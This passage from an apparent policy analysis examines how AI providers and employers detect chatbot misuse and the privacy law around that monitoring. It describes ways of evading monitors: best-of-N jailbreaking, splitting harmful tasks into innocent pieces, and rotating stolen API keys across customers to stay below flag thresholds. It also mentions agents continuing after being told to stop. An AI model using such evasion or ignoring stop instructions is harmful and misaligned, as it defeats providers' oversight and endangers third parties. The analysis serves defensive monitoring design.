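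The base rate of misuse also depends heavily on how misuse is defined. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified customers who accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue (roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion) as having broken its usage policies or commercial terms in the first nine months of 2026. The share of customers who did harm may be quite different, since a few big spenders could account for much of the money and a breach of commercial terms may harm nobody outside Anthropic.

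A monitor with 93.1% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of almost 50% if 5% of sessions broke some rule, but only 0.2% if 100 sessions in a million were harmful. A provider could therefore report respectable precision for rule-breaking in general while its reviewers struggle to find the few cases that matter most.

### What an employer would need to count

PolicyGuard's recall of 96.5% is the closest employer-side equivalent to the Iris result, but an employer can't infer from it whether its own software would catch a fraudster on the sales team. The figure also isn't comparable to Anthropic's bans, which are a count of enforcement actions, not a test result.

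Useful employer figures would include the number of prompts inspected, alerts raised and alerts confirmed by an investigator, along with the results of a test for missed cases. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether a company with three alerts a month has careful staff or a weak monitor, and nobody could responsibly calculate how much the company's monitoring adds to the provider's.

An employer can estimate its monitor's precision by having someone check a sample of alerts. Recall is harder to estimate, even with a large sample of unflagged prompts. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of these at random and finds no misuse, the employer can be 95% confident that misuse makes up less than about 0.3% of all unflagged prompts. If there are a million unflagged prompts, the monitor could still have missed up to about 3,000 cases.

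Planting test prompts is more efficient. If the monitor catches 40 out of 50, the best estimate of its recall is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. This estimate applies only to misuse that resembles the tests, so whoever writes them should try to think like a dishonest employee. The employer should also plant prompts in each place where staff use AI, because a good result in the browser doesn't show that the monitor works in the phone app.

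### Adding the layers together

Suppose a company's employees commit 1,000 acts of misuse with AI in a year, 400 on managed accounts and 600 on personal accounts that the employer can't monitor. The provider catches 70% of the misuse on each kind of account, and the employer catches 50% of the misuse on managed accounts. These figures are invented, and the actual split between managed and personal accounts varies between workplaces.

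The provider catches 700 cases and misses 300, of which 120 are on managed accounts. The total caught depends on how many of those 120 the employer catches.

| How the misses are related | Extra cases from the employer | Total caught |
|---|---|---|
| The employer catches only cases the provider also catches | 0 | 70% |
| Their misses are independent | 60 | 76% |
| The employer catches everything the provider misses on managed accounts | 120 | 82% |

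The 70% and 50% figures can't be added together, because they would total 120%. The employer adds at most 12 percentage points, because it can't see the other 180 cases that the provider missed.

If the misses are independent, the total is:

total recall = p + m × (1 − p) × e

Here p is the provider's recall, m is the share of misuse that happens on managed accounts, and e is the employer's recall on those accounts. Raising the employer's recall from 50% to 90% would bring the total to about 81%. Raising the share of misuse that happens on managed accounts from 40% to 80% would bring it to 82% with the same software. An employer with mediocre detection may therefore catch more misuse by monitoring more of its staff's AI use than by buying a better classifier.

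Treating the layers' misses as independent is probably too optimistic when both layers rely on language models that read the same prompt. Both could miss a request in coded language or a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. They are less likely to miss the same misuse when they use different information. An employer that matches prompts against its customer list can catch misuse that a provider comparing thousands of accounts can't, and vice versa.

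Doing the calculation separately for each kind of misuse is safer. For leaks of company data, the provider's recall may be close to zero because it doesn't know what is confidential. The total would then be 50% of the 40% on managed accounts, or 20%. For stolen API keys, the employer's prompt monitoring usually adds nothing, and the total is whatever the provider catches. An average of 76% across all misuse could hide both weaknesses.

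Acting on a flag from either layer also increases false alarms. If the employer wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions on managed accounts and the provider wrongly flags 1%, together they will wrongly flag up to 3%. Acting only when both layers flag a session would cut false alarms sharply, but if the layers' misses are independent, it would catch only 35% of the misuse on managed accounts.

The provider and the employer could estimate how many cases they both missed by comparing their confirmed cases. Suppose that on managed accounts the provider finds 280 cases and the employer finds 200, with 140 on both lists. The provider found 70% of the employer's cases, so if it also found 70% of all cases, the total is 280 ÷ 0.7, or 400. The two lists together contain 340 different cases, so both would have missed 60.

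This method, which ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, depends on the same assumption of independence. If both layers catch mainly the obvious cases, all 200 of the employer's cases might also be on the provider's list. The method would then estimate a total of 280 cases with none missed, even though both layers had missed another 120. A large overlap between the lists can mean that monitoring is excellent or that both layers miss the same cases, and planting test cases is one of the few ways to tell which.

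## Dividing the work when customers do not want the provider to keep prompts

To detect misuse that unfolds over several conversations, someone has to store those conversations, and many organisations with sensitive data don't want the provider to do it. Suppose a law firm is defending a man accused of hacking. Over a week, one of its lawyers pastes evidence from the case into Claude, including malware and messages in which her client discusses targets, and asks how the attack worked. A monitor that compares her requests could easily flag her as someone planning an attack. If Anthropic staff then check the stored conversations, outsiders will read privileged legal material. But if Anthropic deletes each conversation after answering, it won't notice the pattern when someone really is planning an attack.

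Banks and hospitals have similar difficulties. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see some of their information, such as drug-safety reports, and that their own staff have the training and clearance to handle it. Letting another company store the data also creates a lot of work, because a business may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts.

### The usual 30 days, and who is exempt

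OpenAI can keep entries in its abuse monitoring log beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Approved API customers can get one of two exemptions. Under modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of the log, but the customer can still use features that store text for other reasons, such as saved conversations. Zero data retention (ZDR) also stops OpenAI from saving responses for the customer to retrieve later.

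Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover every feature. OpenAI keeps documents uploaded through its file service until they expire or someone deletes them. Anthropic's API also has features that fall outside a customer's ZDR agreement, and it doesn't block them, so a developer can lose the protection for some data without realising it.

OpenAI makes customers with either exemption responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. How well this works depends on the customer. A bank probably has a team that investigates its staff, while a ten-person start-up may have nobody to do this.

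Customers other than banks and hospitals can also get these exemptions. Any customer that wants OpenAI to store its API data outside the United States must first get OpenAI's approval for abuse monitoring controls, so OpenAI's ordinary logs are likely to contain less from customers in Europe or Japan than from American ones.

Microsoft offers its own version of modified abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it runs on Azure, and warns that it may detect abuse less accurately for customers who use this option.

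Under ZDR, both companies still run automated checks on each request, and Anthropic keeps the results even when it deletes the text. It could use them to notice an account that keeps triggering its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, if its automated systems flag a session, it may also keep the prompts and responses for up to two years, even for a customer with ZDR. Investigators can then read the flagged session, but not earlier requests that looked innocent and that Anthropic has already deleted.

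ZDR can also leave the employer without its own records. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives employers access to their staff's conversations, doesn't capture sessions on employees' machines when those sessions are under ZDR. A company that asks for ZDR to protect its secrets may later be unable to investigate an employee who leaked them.

### Anthropic requires retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up wherever they wanted to use these models. A company could turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, so a law firm could have used Fable, a covered model, for its marketing and an older model for its cases. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule didn't affect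 consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic gave two main examples of misuse that a provider would miss if it checked each request on its own. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. The other is a long campaign of espionage or extortion, in which the individual requests may look like ordinary technical work.

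Best-of-N jailbreaking is a fairly weak reason to store conversations, since a provider could catch much of it by counting how often an account triggers a classifier. Espionage is a better reason, because those counts wouldn't show whether a hundred questions about network equipment belonged to one attack.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

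These controls didn't satisfy many of the customers who had wanted ZDR. Anthropic says that these customers generally understood why it wanted their data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for comparing a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts Anthropic's premise that harmful intentions may become clear only across several interactions. OpenAI also wants to detect AI agents that misbehave without anyone asking them to, for example by continuing to act after the user tells them to stop.

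OpenAI began rolling the system out to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consulting firm's summary of OpenAI's terms and implementation guide. For a customer with ZDR, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account.
2. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request and response individually.
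3. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's storage, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the text sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that records where the text is.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
5. If they find likely misuse, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity.
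6. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose what to share with OpenAI.

Customers can also add an encryption key of their own, in which case OpenAI's key can't decrypt the text by itself.

The third step limits what the system can detect. Suppose someone planning a break-in spreads three innocent-looking questions over separate conversations. If no classifier refers any of them, OpenAI can compare only those that the sampling rule selected. If the sampling rate were 10%, the chance that it stored at least two of the three would be about 3%. A long campaign would be much easier to detect, since OpenAI would store about 20 out of 200 requests. To detect short attacks better, OpenAI could set the classifiers to refer anything slightly suspicious, or sample whole accounts instead of single requests.

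The gaps also affect the customer, whose storage won't contain most of what its staff asked. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research warning that PSP is not a forensic record for businesses. To investigate an alert properly, a customer also needs its own logs.

PSP is for business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT accounts never had ZDR and that their data settings stay the same. PSP therefore gives no advantage to a criminal with an ordinary subscription.

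OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models. It can then apply one of two other arrangements:

- **Private Retention** keeps the text in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's staff can't review it unless the law requires them to.
- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and lets its staff read them. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

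In both cases OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand. Separately, it scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for manual review, even if the customer has ZDR.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They flag what they find to the customer.

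Anthropic lets customers choose these protections separately. For example, a company without a security team might use its own storage but still allow Anthropic's staff to review flags. EFS is free, but the cloud company charges to store, read and write the data.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from customers. "Drops" is a bit misleading for EFS because, as The Stack notes, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The main change is where customers store the data and who reads it.

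Until EFS is ready for them, Anthropic has exempted eligible organisations from the retention requirement, so they can use the Fable models with full ZDR for their own internal business applications. Its checks on individual requests still apply, and it can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. The compromise is awkward because Anthropic had argued that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, and it is now running some of its most capable models for these customers without doing so. The risk may be acceptable if the exemption is short and the customers are well-run banks, but it grows with each month of delay.

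In late November, Anthropic was still describing EFS as a phased rollout that had not yet reached everyone. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where companies apply, warns that completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

The table compares the original 30-day rule with the two newer systems. The EFS column shows the case where the customer has turned on all three protections.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
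|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud platform. Eligible customers can add their own | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds its own | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What the provider's staff learn from a flag | Approved reviewers can read the conversation | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
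| Who reviews the flagged text | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Who can enforce | Anthropic | OpenAI | The customer acts on flags. The announcement doesn't explain Anthropic's role |
| Main exceptions | Anthropic can keep flagged text for longer | Suspected child abuse images, and Safety Retention | Not specified in the announcement |

Before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said the disagreement was about evidence. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS moves Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. It may go further, since OpenAI has said it receives a category and severity for each alert, and Anthropic hasn't said what, if anything, it receives.

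### Where a local reviewer helps

These systems work well for users like the lawyer with the hacking case. EFS might flag her requests, but a colleague could clear her as quickly as the security tester's employer could clear him, without anyone outside the firm reading the evidence.

EFS also works well against the use of stolen API keys. If a thief steals a key from a company with ordinary ZDR, the provider deletes the thief's prompts along with the company's. Anthropic cites credential theft as one reason it wants stored data. Under EFS, the flag goes to the key's owner, who can tell whether the requests are its own and has a strong incentive to cancel the key if they aren't.

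All this depends on someone reading the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.56% of sessions, as Reflection AI's probe did for ordinary coding, a company with 20,000 sessions a day would get 112 false alarms. At five minutes each, clearing them would take more than nine hours a day. EFS should raise far fewer alarms because it looks for patterns of serious misuse, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include an estimate of how many.

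The delay matters as well as the workload. If a company's security staff work office hours, a flag that arrives on Friday evening could wait until Monday. An attacker with a stolen key could do a lot in that time, and a provider with its own night shift might have stopped him.

### When the reviewer has a reason to look away

EFS would probably do little about an employer like LKM, the French agency behind the fake news websites, because LKM itself would receive the flags. Anthropic's examples of what EFS looks for also don't include influence operations, although the list isn't complete.

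The strongest protection against this is that customers have to qualify for zero data retention. Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who gets it, and they would presumably be more willing to approve a large bank than an obscure advertising agency. But a respectable organisation can still have a dishonest department, or change owners after the provider has approved it.

A customer can also handle real misuse too quietly. Suppose a flag leads a bank to discover that one of its analysts has been using Claude to break into a competitor's systems. The bank will want to stop him, but it has much less reason to tell the competitor or the police, because that could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity. Unless the law requires a report, the bank might dismiss him and say nothing, and he could do the same thing at his next job. An investigator at Anthropic who had read the conversations could have warned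 the competitor.

PSP deals with this better than EFS appears to, because OpenAI learns that there is a problem and can act without the customer's agreement. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide that covers the older model GPT-5, suggests how it might do so. The guide describes a process based on risk scores. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

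Cutting off a whole hospital because of one employee would be drastic. OpenAI's solution is for customers to attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can block only that person. This works only if the customer assigns the identifiers honestly, since a company that wanted to protect a user could give him a new one every day.

Mistakes are also harder to correct when the provider acts only on an alert's category and severity. If OpenAI restricts the law firm because of a "cyber, high severity" alert, the firm has to decide whether to reveal privileged evidence to appeal. A dishonest customer can appeal more easily by sharing only the three conversations that support its story. OpenAI could ask for everything connected to the alert and leave the restriction in place if the customer refused.

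The customer also holds the evidence. OpenAI requires the customer to keep the stored exchanges for 30 days, but an administrator who controls the storage may be able to delete them. Since OpenAI keeps an index, it should be able to tell that a record is missing, though not what was in it. A provider could reasonably suspend a customer over missing records, because otherwise deleting the evidence would be a good way to hide misuse.

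OpenAI's last resort is Safety Retention, which lets its staff read what a suspicious customer's users are asking. OpenAI gives the customer written notice before the retention begins, so a guilty customer can stop or switch to another provider first. This may end the misuse of OpenAI's model, but investigators could lose their chance to find out who was behind it and whom they had harmed.

### Patterns that cross several customers

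The French-speaking hacker who rotated his requests among stolen keys would be difficult to catch if each customer held its own records. If an attacker sends four suspicious requests with each of ten companies' keys, and the monitor raises a flag only after five from any one customer, nobody receives an alert. A provider that could compare all 40 requests would have a much better chance of noticing the attacker.

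OpenAI mentions detecting bad actors who coordinate across accounts, and Anthropic mentions detecting tasks spread over many sessions and accounts. Neither announcement makes clear whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. A provider could compare customers without pooling their conversations, for example by keeping a hash of each piece of malware it encounters and looking for the same hash elsewhere. But an attacker can easily change the code to produce a different hash, and a record detailed enough to recognise the rewritten version might reveal something about the customer's work.

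To judge how private an arrangement is, customers should ask what the provider still holds after deleting or handing over the text. With PSP, the provider still holds at least the index and the alerts.

### Checking that the systems work

A customer can't easily confirm that the detection software reads its data only for the agreed purpose and reports only a category and a severity. Gogia thinks that the design is feasible and that verifying it is the hard part. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a chip, where even the machine's operator can't read the data. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there.

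Attestation proves that a particular program is running, but someone still has to inspect that program, and inspect it again whenever it changes. Tetali lists software updates among unsolved challenges, along with appeals and incidents. Providers need to update their monitors quickly when attackers find a way around them, which leaves customers little time to check each new version.

Not reading conversations also makes it harder for a provider to improve its monitors. Alfano and colleagues' probe, for example, improved when they trained it on more realistic sessions. If OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation, they can't tell whether the flag was right or label the conversation for training. They can still learn from consumer accounts and ordinary business customers, but the mistakes a monitor makes on a law firm's case files may not appear in those conversations.

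Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave error rates or the exact criteria for raising a flag when announcing its system. Keeping some of the criteria secret makes sense because attackers would use them to avoid detection, but that reason applies much less to error rates. Without error rates, a customer can't plan how many reviewers it needs, and an outsider can't judge how much detection the provider has given up for privacy.

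Customers could supply some of the missing figures. Under EFS they will review the flags, so they will know how many were correct. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk could collect these counts and publish a total without revealing anyone's prompts. Anthropic consulted this group, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The total would give the monitor's precision, at least for banks that report honestly. To estimate recall, the banks could arrange with Anthropic to plant realistic attacks, spread them over several sessions and banks, and count how many produce a flag.

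## Checking what privacy law allows at each layer

A bank that agrees to review its own staff's flagged prompts must also do so lawfully. In the United States, an employer can read most prompts on its own systems if it has told staff beforehand. In Europe, it must also show that it needs to read them, and in Germany, staff representatives can delay the monitoring until they agree to it. The rules for providers restrict what they do with a prompt after reading it more than whether they may read it.

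### Consent in American workplaces

The main federal law on intercepting messages is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), anyone who intentionally intercepts an electronic communication can face up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines "electronic communication" to include almost any transfer of writing or data, so a prompt on its way to a chatbot very probably counts as one. An employer that decrypts its staff's prompts must therefore qualify for an exception.

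The most dependable exception is consent. Interception is lawful if one party to the communication agreed beforehand and the purpose isn't to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An employee who signs a policy stating that the company reads her prompts has consented, even if she signed reluctantly.

Employers can also point to two business exceptions. The first lets a communications provider intercept messages when necessary to run its service or to protect its rights or property. That may cover an employer's own email system, but a prompt to ChatGPT uses OpenAI's service, and the employer's network only carries it. The second exempts certain equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. Its wording still refers to telegraph instruments, and it is hard to predict whether a court would apply it to a decrypting proxy.

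Adem, Mitchell and Pontious argue in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* that the exceptions leave much AI-driven monitoring outside meaningful federal regulation. But courts read employers' policies closely. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), an employee had emailed her lawyer from a personal account on a company laptop. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that she could still expect privacy because the company's monitoring policy was ambiguous. In *City of Ontario v. Quon*, the US Supreme Court accepted a public employer's review of text messages on work pagers because the review had a work-related purpose and a limited scope. An employer whose policy mentions "internet use" but not AI prompts or personal accounts risks a dispute like *Stengart*.

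Some states are stricter than federal law. California's wiretapping statute requires the consent of everyone in a conversation. According to the law firm Jones Walker, courts there disagree about whether a vendor whose software processes website chats in real time is an extension of the website's owner or a possible eavesdropper. A security vendor that reads staff prompts could be called an eavesdropper too, so an employer with people in California should name the vendor in its policy.

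Consent to network monitoring also doesn't allow an employer to log in to someone's personal account. The Stored Communications Act (SCA), another part of ECPA, forbids unauthorised access to stored messages. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York ruled against an employer that had used a password saved on a work computer to read a former employee's Hotmail. An investigator who opens a returned laptop and finds a personal ChatGPT account still signed in should not read the chat history.

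### State notice laws

Several states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring.

| State | What the employer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Give written notice on hiring, have the employee acknowledge it, and post a notice at work | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for repeat offences |
| Connecticut | Give written notice of the types of monitoring and the places where it may occur, and post it there | Same as New York |
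| Delaware | Either show a notice on each day of use or give one notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 per violation |
| Maine | Tell staff before monitoring starts and once a year, and tell candidates at interview | $100 to $500 per violation |

New York Civil Rights Law's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring* covers "internet access or usage", which would include visits to a chatbot. It exempts processes that manage the type or volume of internet traffic, don't target a particular person, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* has a nearly identical exemption. These exemptions might cover a filter that only blocks a malicious website, but probably not one that extracts prompts and files them under employees' names.

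Connecticut expanded its employee monitoring law on 1 October 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) lets an employer monitor without notice when it reasonably suspects illegal conduct and expects the monitoring to produce evidence. New employees must now receive a plain-language statement about this before they start work. An employer with reasonable security grounds doesn't have to disclose the exact location of the monitoring. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) advises employers to check whether the law covers their chatbots and AI note-takers. The law's definition of monitoring covers only information collected on the employer's premises, so it is less clear how the law applies to people working from home.

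Maine's law passed without the governor's signature on 11 January 2026, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York* gives July as its start date. The law lets employees refuse to install data-collection software on their own devices, and the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026) adds that an employer can't punish them for asserting their rights under the law. A company in Maine that wants to monitor AI use on employees' personal phones therefore needs their agreement.

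A large company would be unwise to ignore the fines, even though they are small, because an employer that never gave notice will also struggle to prove consent under the federal wiretapping law, which lets employees sue for damages.

### Union organising and automated discipline

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay or organise a union. Employers may not spy on that activity or create the impression that they are. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board proposed a tougher test for electronic monitoring. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, but the rule against spying still applies.

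Suppose an employee asks the company's chatbot to improve a leaflet about low pay, and the employer's software logs the prompt along with thousands of others. Keeping this general log is probably legal. The employer faces much more legal risk if a manager then searches the log for the word "union", or if the security team writes a custom topic for labour organising. It can reduce that risk by deciding in advance who may search the log and for what.

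California has also begun to regulate how employers use monitoring results. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes four laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. One bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. An employer could still use software to flag a prompt as a leak, but couldn't dismiss the employee based on that flag alone. Another law restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions.

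### Necessity in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when software processes information about identifiable people. Scanning an employee's prompt counts as processing, even if the employer keeps nothing.

An employer needs a legal basis for the scan. Consent is the main basis in the United States, but it rarely counts in Europe because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Most private employers there rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The employer must have a genuine interest, such as protecting customer data, and the monitoring must be necessary to serve it. The employer must then weigh that interest against the interests of its staff.

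Necessity is the hardest requirement to meet for an employer that wants to keep every prompt. If a filter can stop customer records from leaving without storing any harmless prompts, the employer will struggle to justify keeping them. A full record will also contain things people asked about their health, religion or union membership. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them.

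The employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the employer describes the monitoring, tests whether it is necessary, and sets out how the risks will be reduced. European regulators cite systematic employee monitoring as an example of processing that needs an assessment.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments also bind the UK, set out a more detailed test in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account for customers. The company banned personal use, recorded his messages for about a week, and dismissed him after finding intimate conversations with his fiancée and his brother. The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. It told national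 courts to ask:

- whether the employer told the employee about the monitoring beforehand, and what it would involve
- how much the employer monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had good reasons, which must be stronger for reading messages than for recording that someone sent them
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the employer did with the results, and how this affected the employee
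- what safeguards the employee had, especially against an employer reading messages without warning

Romania's courts had accepted the ban on personal use as sufficient, without establishing that the employee knew the company might read what he wrote. An employer today could easily make the same mistake by banning personal chatbots and assuming the ban entitles it to read employees' conversations with them.

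The third question fits AI monitoring well. An employer needs less justification to log that someone visited DeepSeek eight times than to log the eight conversations. It could start by logging visits and log conversations only where it finds a problem.

### Works councils in Germany

German employees can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with their employer. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer has another purpose for it, so the rule covers a prompt filter that records usernames. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

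In the best-known decision on chatbots, however, the Hamburg labour court rejected a group works council's application on 16 January 2024. Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) describes how the employer had published guidelines on its intranet for using ChatGPT and let staff use it through their own accounts. The works council objected that the employer had not asked for its agreement. According to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), the court's reasons included that ChatGPT was not installed on company devices and that employees used private accounts. OpenAI might record what they typed, but the employer had no access to those records and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone.

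The ruling came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so other courts may not follow it. It also gives employers an odd incentive, because a company can avoid negotiating with its works council over ChatGPT by sending staff to the accounts it is least able to monitor. If the company later installs a filter that reads those accounts, the ruling's reasoning no longer applies, and the company needs the works council's agreement.

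A works council's agreement doesn't by itself make monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a German employer's personnel software, that a works agreement has to meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity. German courts have also excluded evidence from excessive monitoring. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use keystroke logs and regular screenshots to defend its dismissal of a web developer, and the developer won. The employer had announced that it would log computer use, but it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it installed the software. Storing every prompt an employee types may carry a similar legal risk, because the record would closely resemble a keystroke log.

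### The AI Act's later start date

The EU's AI Act classes certain workplace systems as high-risk, including AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An employer must inform affected staff and their representatives before using such a system, keep its logs for at least six months, and have competent people oversee it.

These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main obligations for this group of systems now start on 2 December 2027.

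Whether a prompt filter is high-risk under the EU AI Act will depend on what it does. A rule that looks for card numbers checks the text and hardly evaluates the worker. A system that learns each employee's normal behaviour and ranks staff by how suspicious they seem is much closer to what the Act describes. Since February 2025, the Act has also generally banned employers from using AI to infer emotions at work, so a monitor that scores prompts for signs of frustration would be a bad idea in Europe as well as California.

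### Guidance and a tribunal case in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2023 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers. The guidance tells employers to identify a legal basis, choose the least intrusive means, explain the monitoring to staff and complete an impact assessment when the risk is high. It also notes that people expect more privacy at home than in an office. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as when telling staff would make a suspected crime harder to investigate.

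Firmer rules may follow the UK government's consultation on workplace monitoring, which closed on 30 September 2026. Illingworth lists the options as a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before introducing monitoring, or guidance without legal force.

Employment law can limit what an employer does with the messages it reads. After one report of misuse at a contact centre in Dundee, the telecoms company BT reviewed three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal and received £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found the dismissals unfair because the managers had made up their minds in advance, but BT had already read the messages by the time of the ruling.

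### A company in New York and Berlin

Suppose a company has 200 staff in New York and 80 in Berlin, where there is a works council. It wants to decrypt all AI traffic on work laptops and store every prompt for a year. In New York it should do the following:

1. Give all staff a written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post it where they will see it. The statute refers to notice on hiring, but notifying existing staff costs little.
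2. Have staff sign a policy that specifically mentions AI prompts, decryption and personal accounts on work laptops.
3. Exempt sites the company has no reason to read, such as health portals and private email.
4. Decide who may search the stored prompts, and forbid searches for union activity.
5. Set a deletion date, with a way to suspend deletion if a lawsuit looks likely.

New York's notice law requires only the first step. The second provides the consent that federal law requires, and the rest reduce the chance of a privacy or labour claim. A careful company could probably finish all the steps within about a month.

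In Berlin the list is longer:

1. Reach an agreement with the works council before turning the filter on, even for a trial.
2. Write down the purpose, the legal basis, and why a less intrusive method wouldn't work.
3. Complete an impact assessment with advice from the company's data protection officer. If a high risk remains, consult the Berlin data protection authority before starting.
4. Tell staff what the filter collects, why, who can read it and for how long.
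5. Sign a data-processing contract with the filter's vendor. If analysts in New York will read prompts from Berlin, set up a lawful way to transfer the data out of the EU.
6. Agree how the filter will treat private use. German lawyers have long disagreed about whether an employer that allows it must also respect telecommunications secrecy.
7. Check before December 2027 whether the AI Act treats the software as high-risk.

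The plan would probably fail at the second step. If each person in Berlin sends 20 prompts a day for 220 days a year, the company would store 352,000 prompts annually, nearly all of them harmless. It would have to explain why it needs them all, and wanting to be able to look back is a weak reason.

Now suppose it stores only flagged prompts, and the filter flags 1% of them.

| | Store every prompt | Store only flagged prompts |
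|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent in New York | Needed | Still needed |
| Works council's agreement in Berlin | Needed | Still needed |
| Impact assessment in Berlin | Needed | Still needed, but the risks are smaller |
| Berlin prompts stored per year | 352,000 | 3,520 |
| Chance of passing Europe's necessity test | Poor | Much better, if the rules are narrow |

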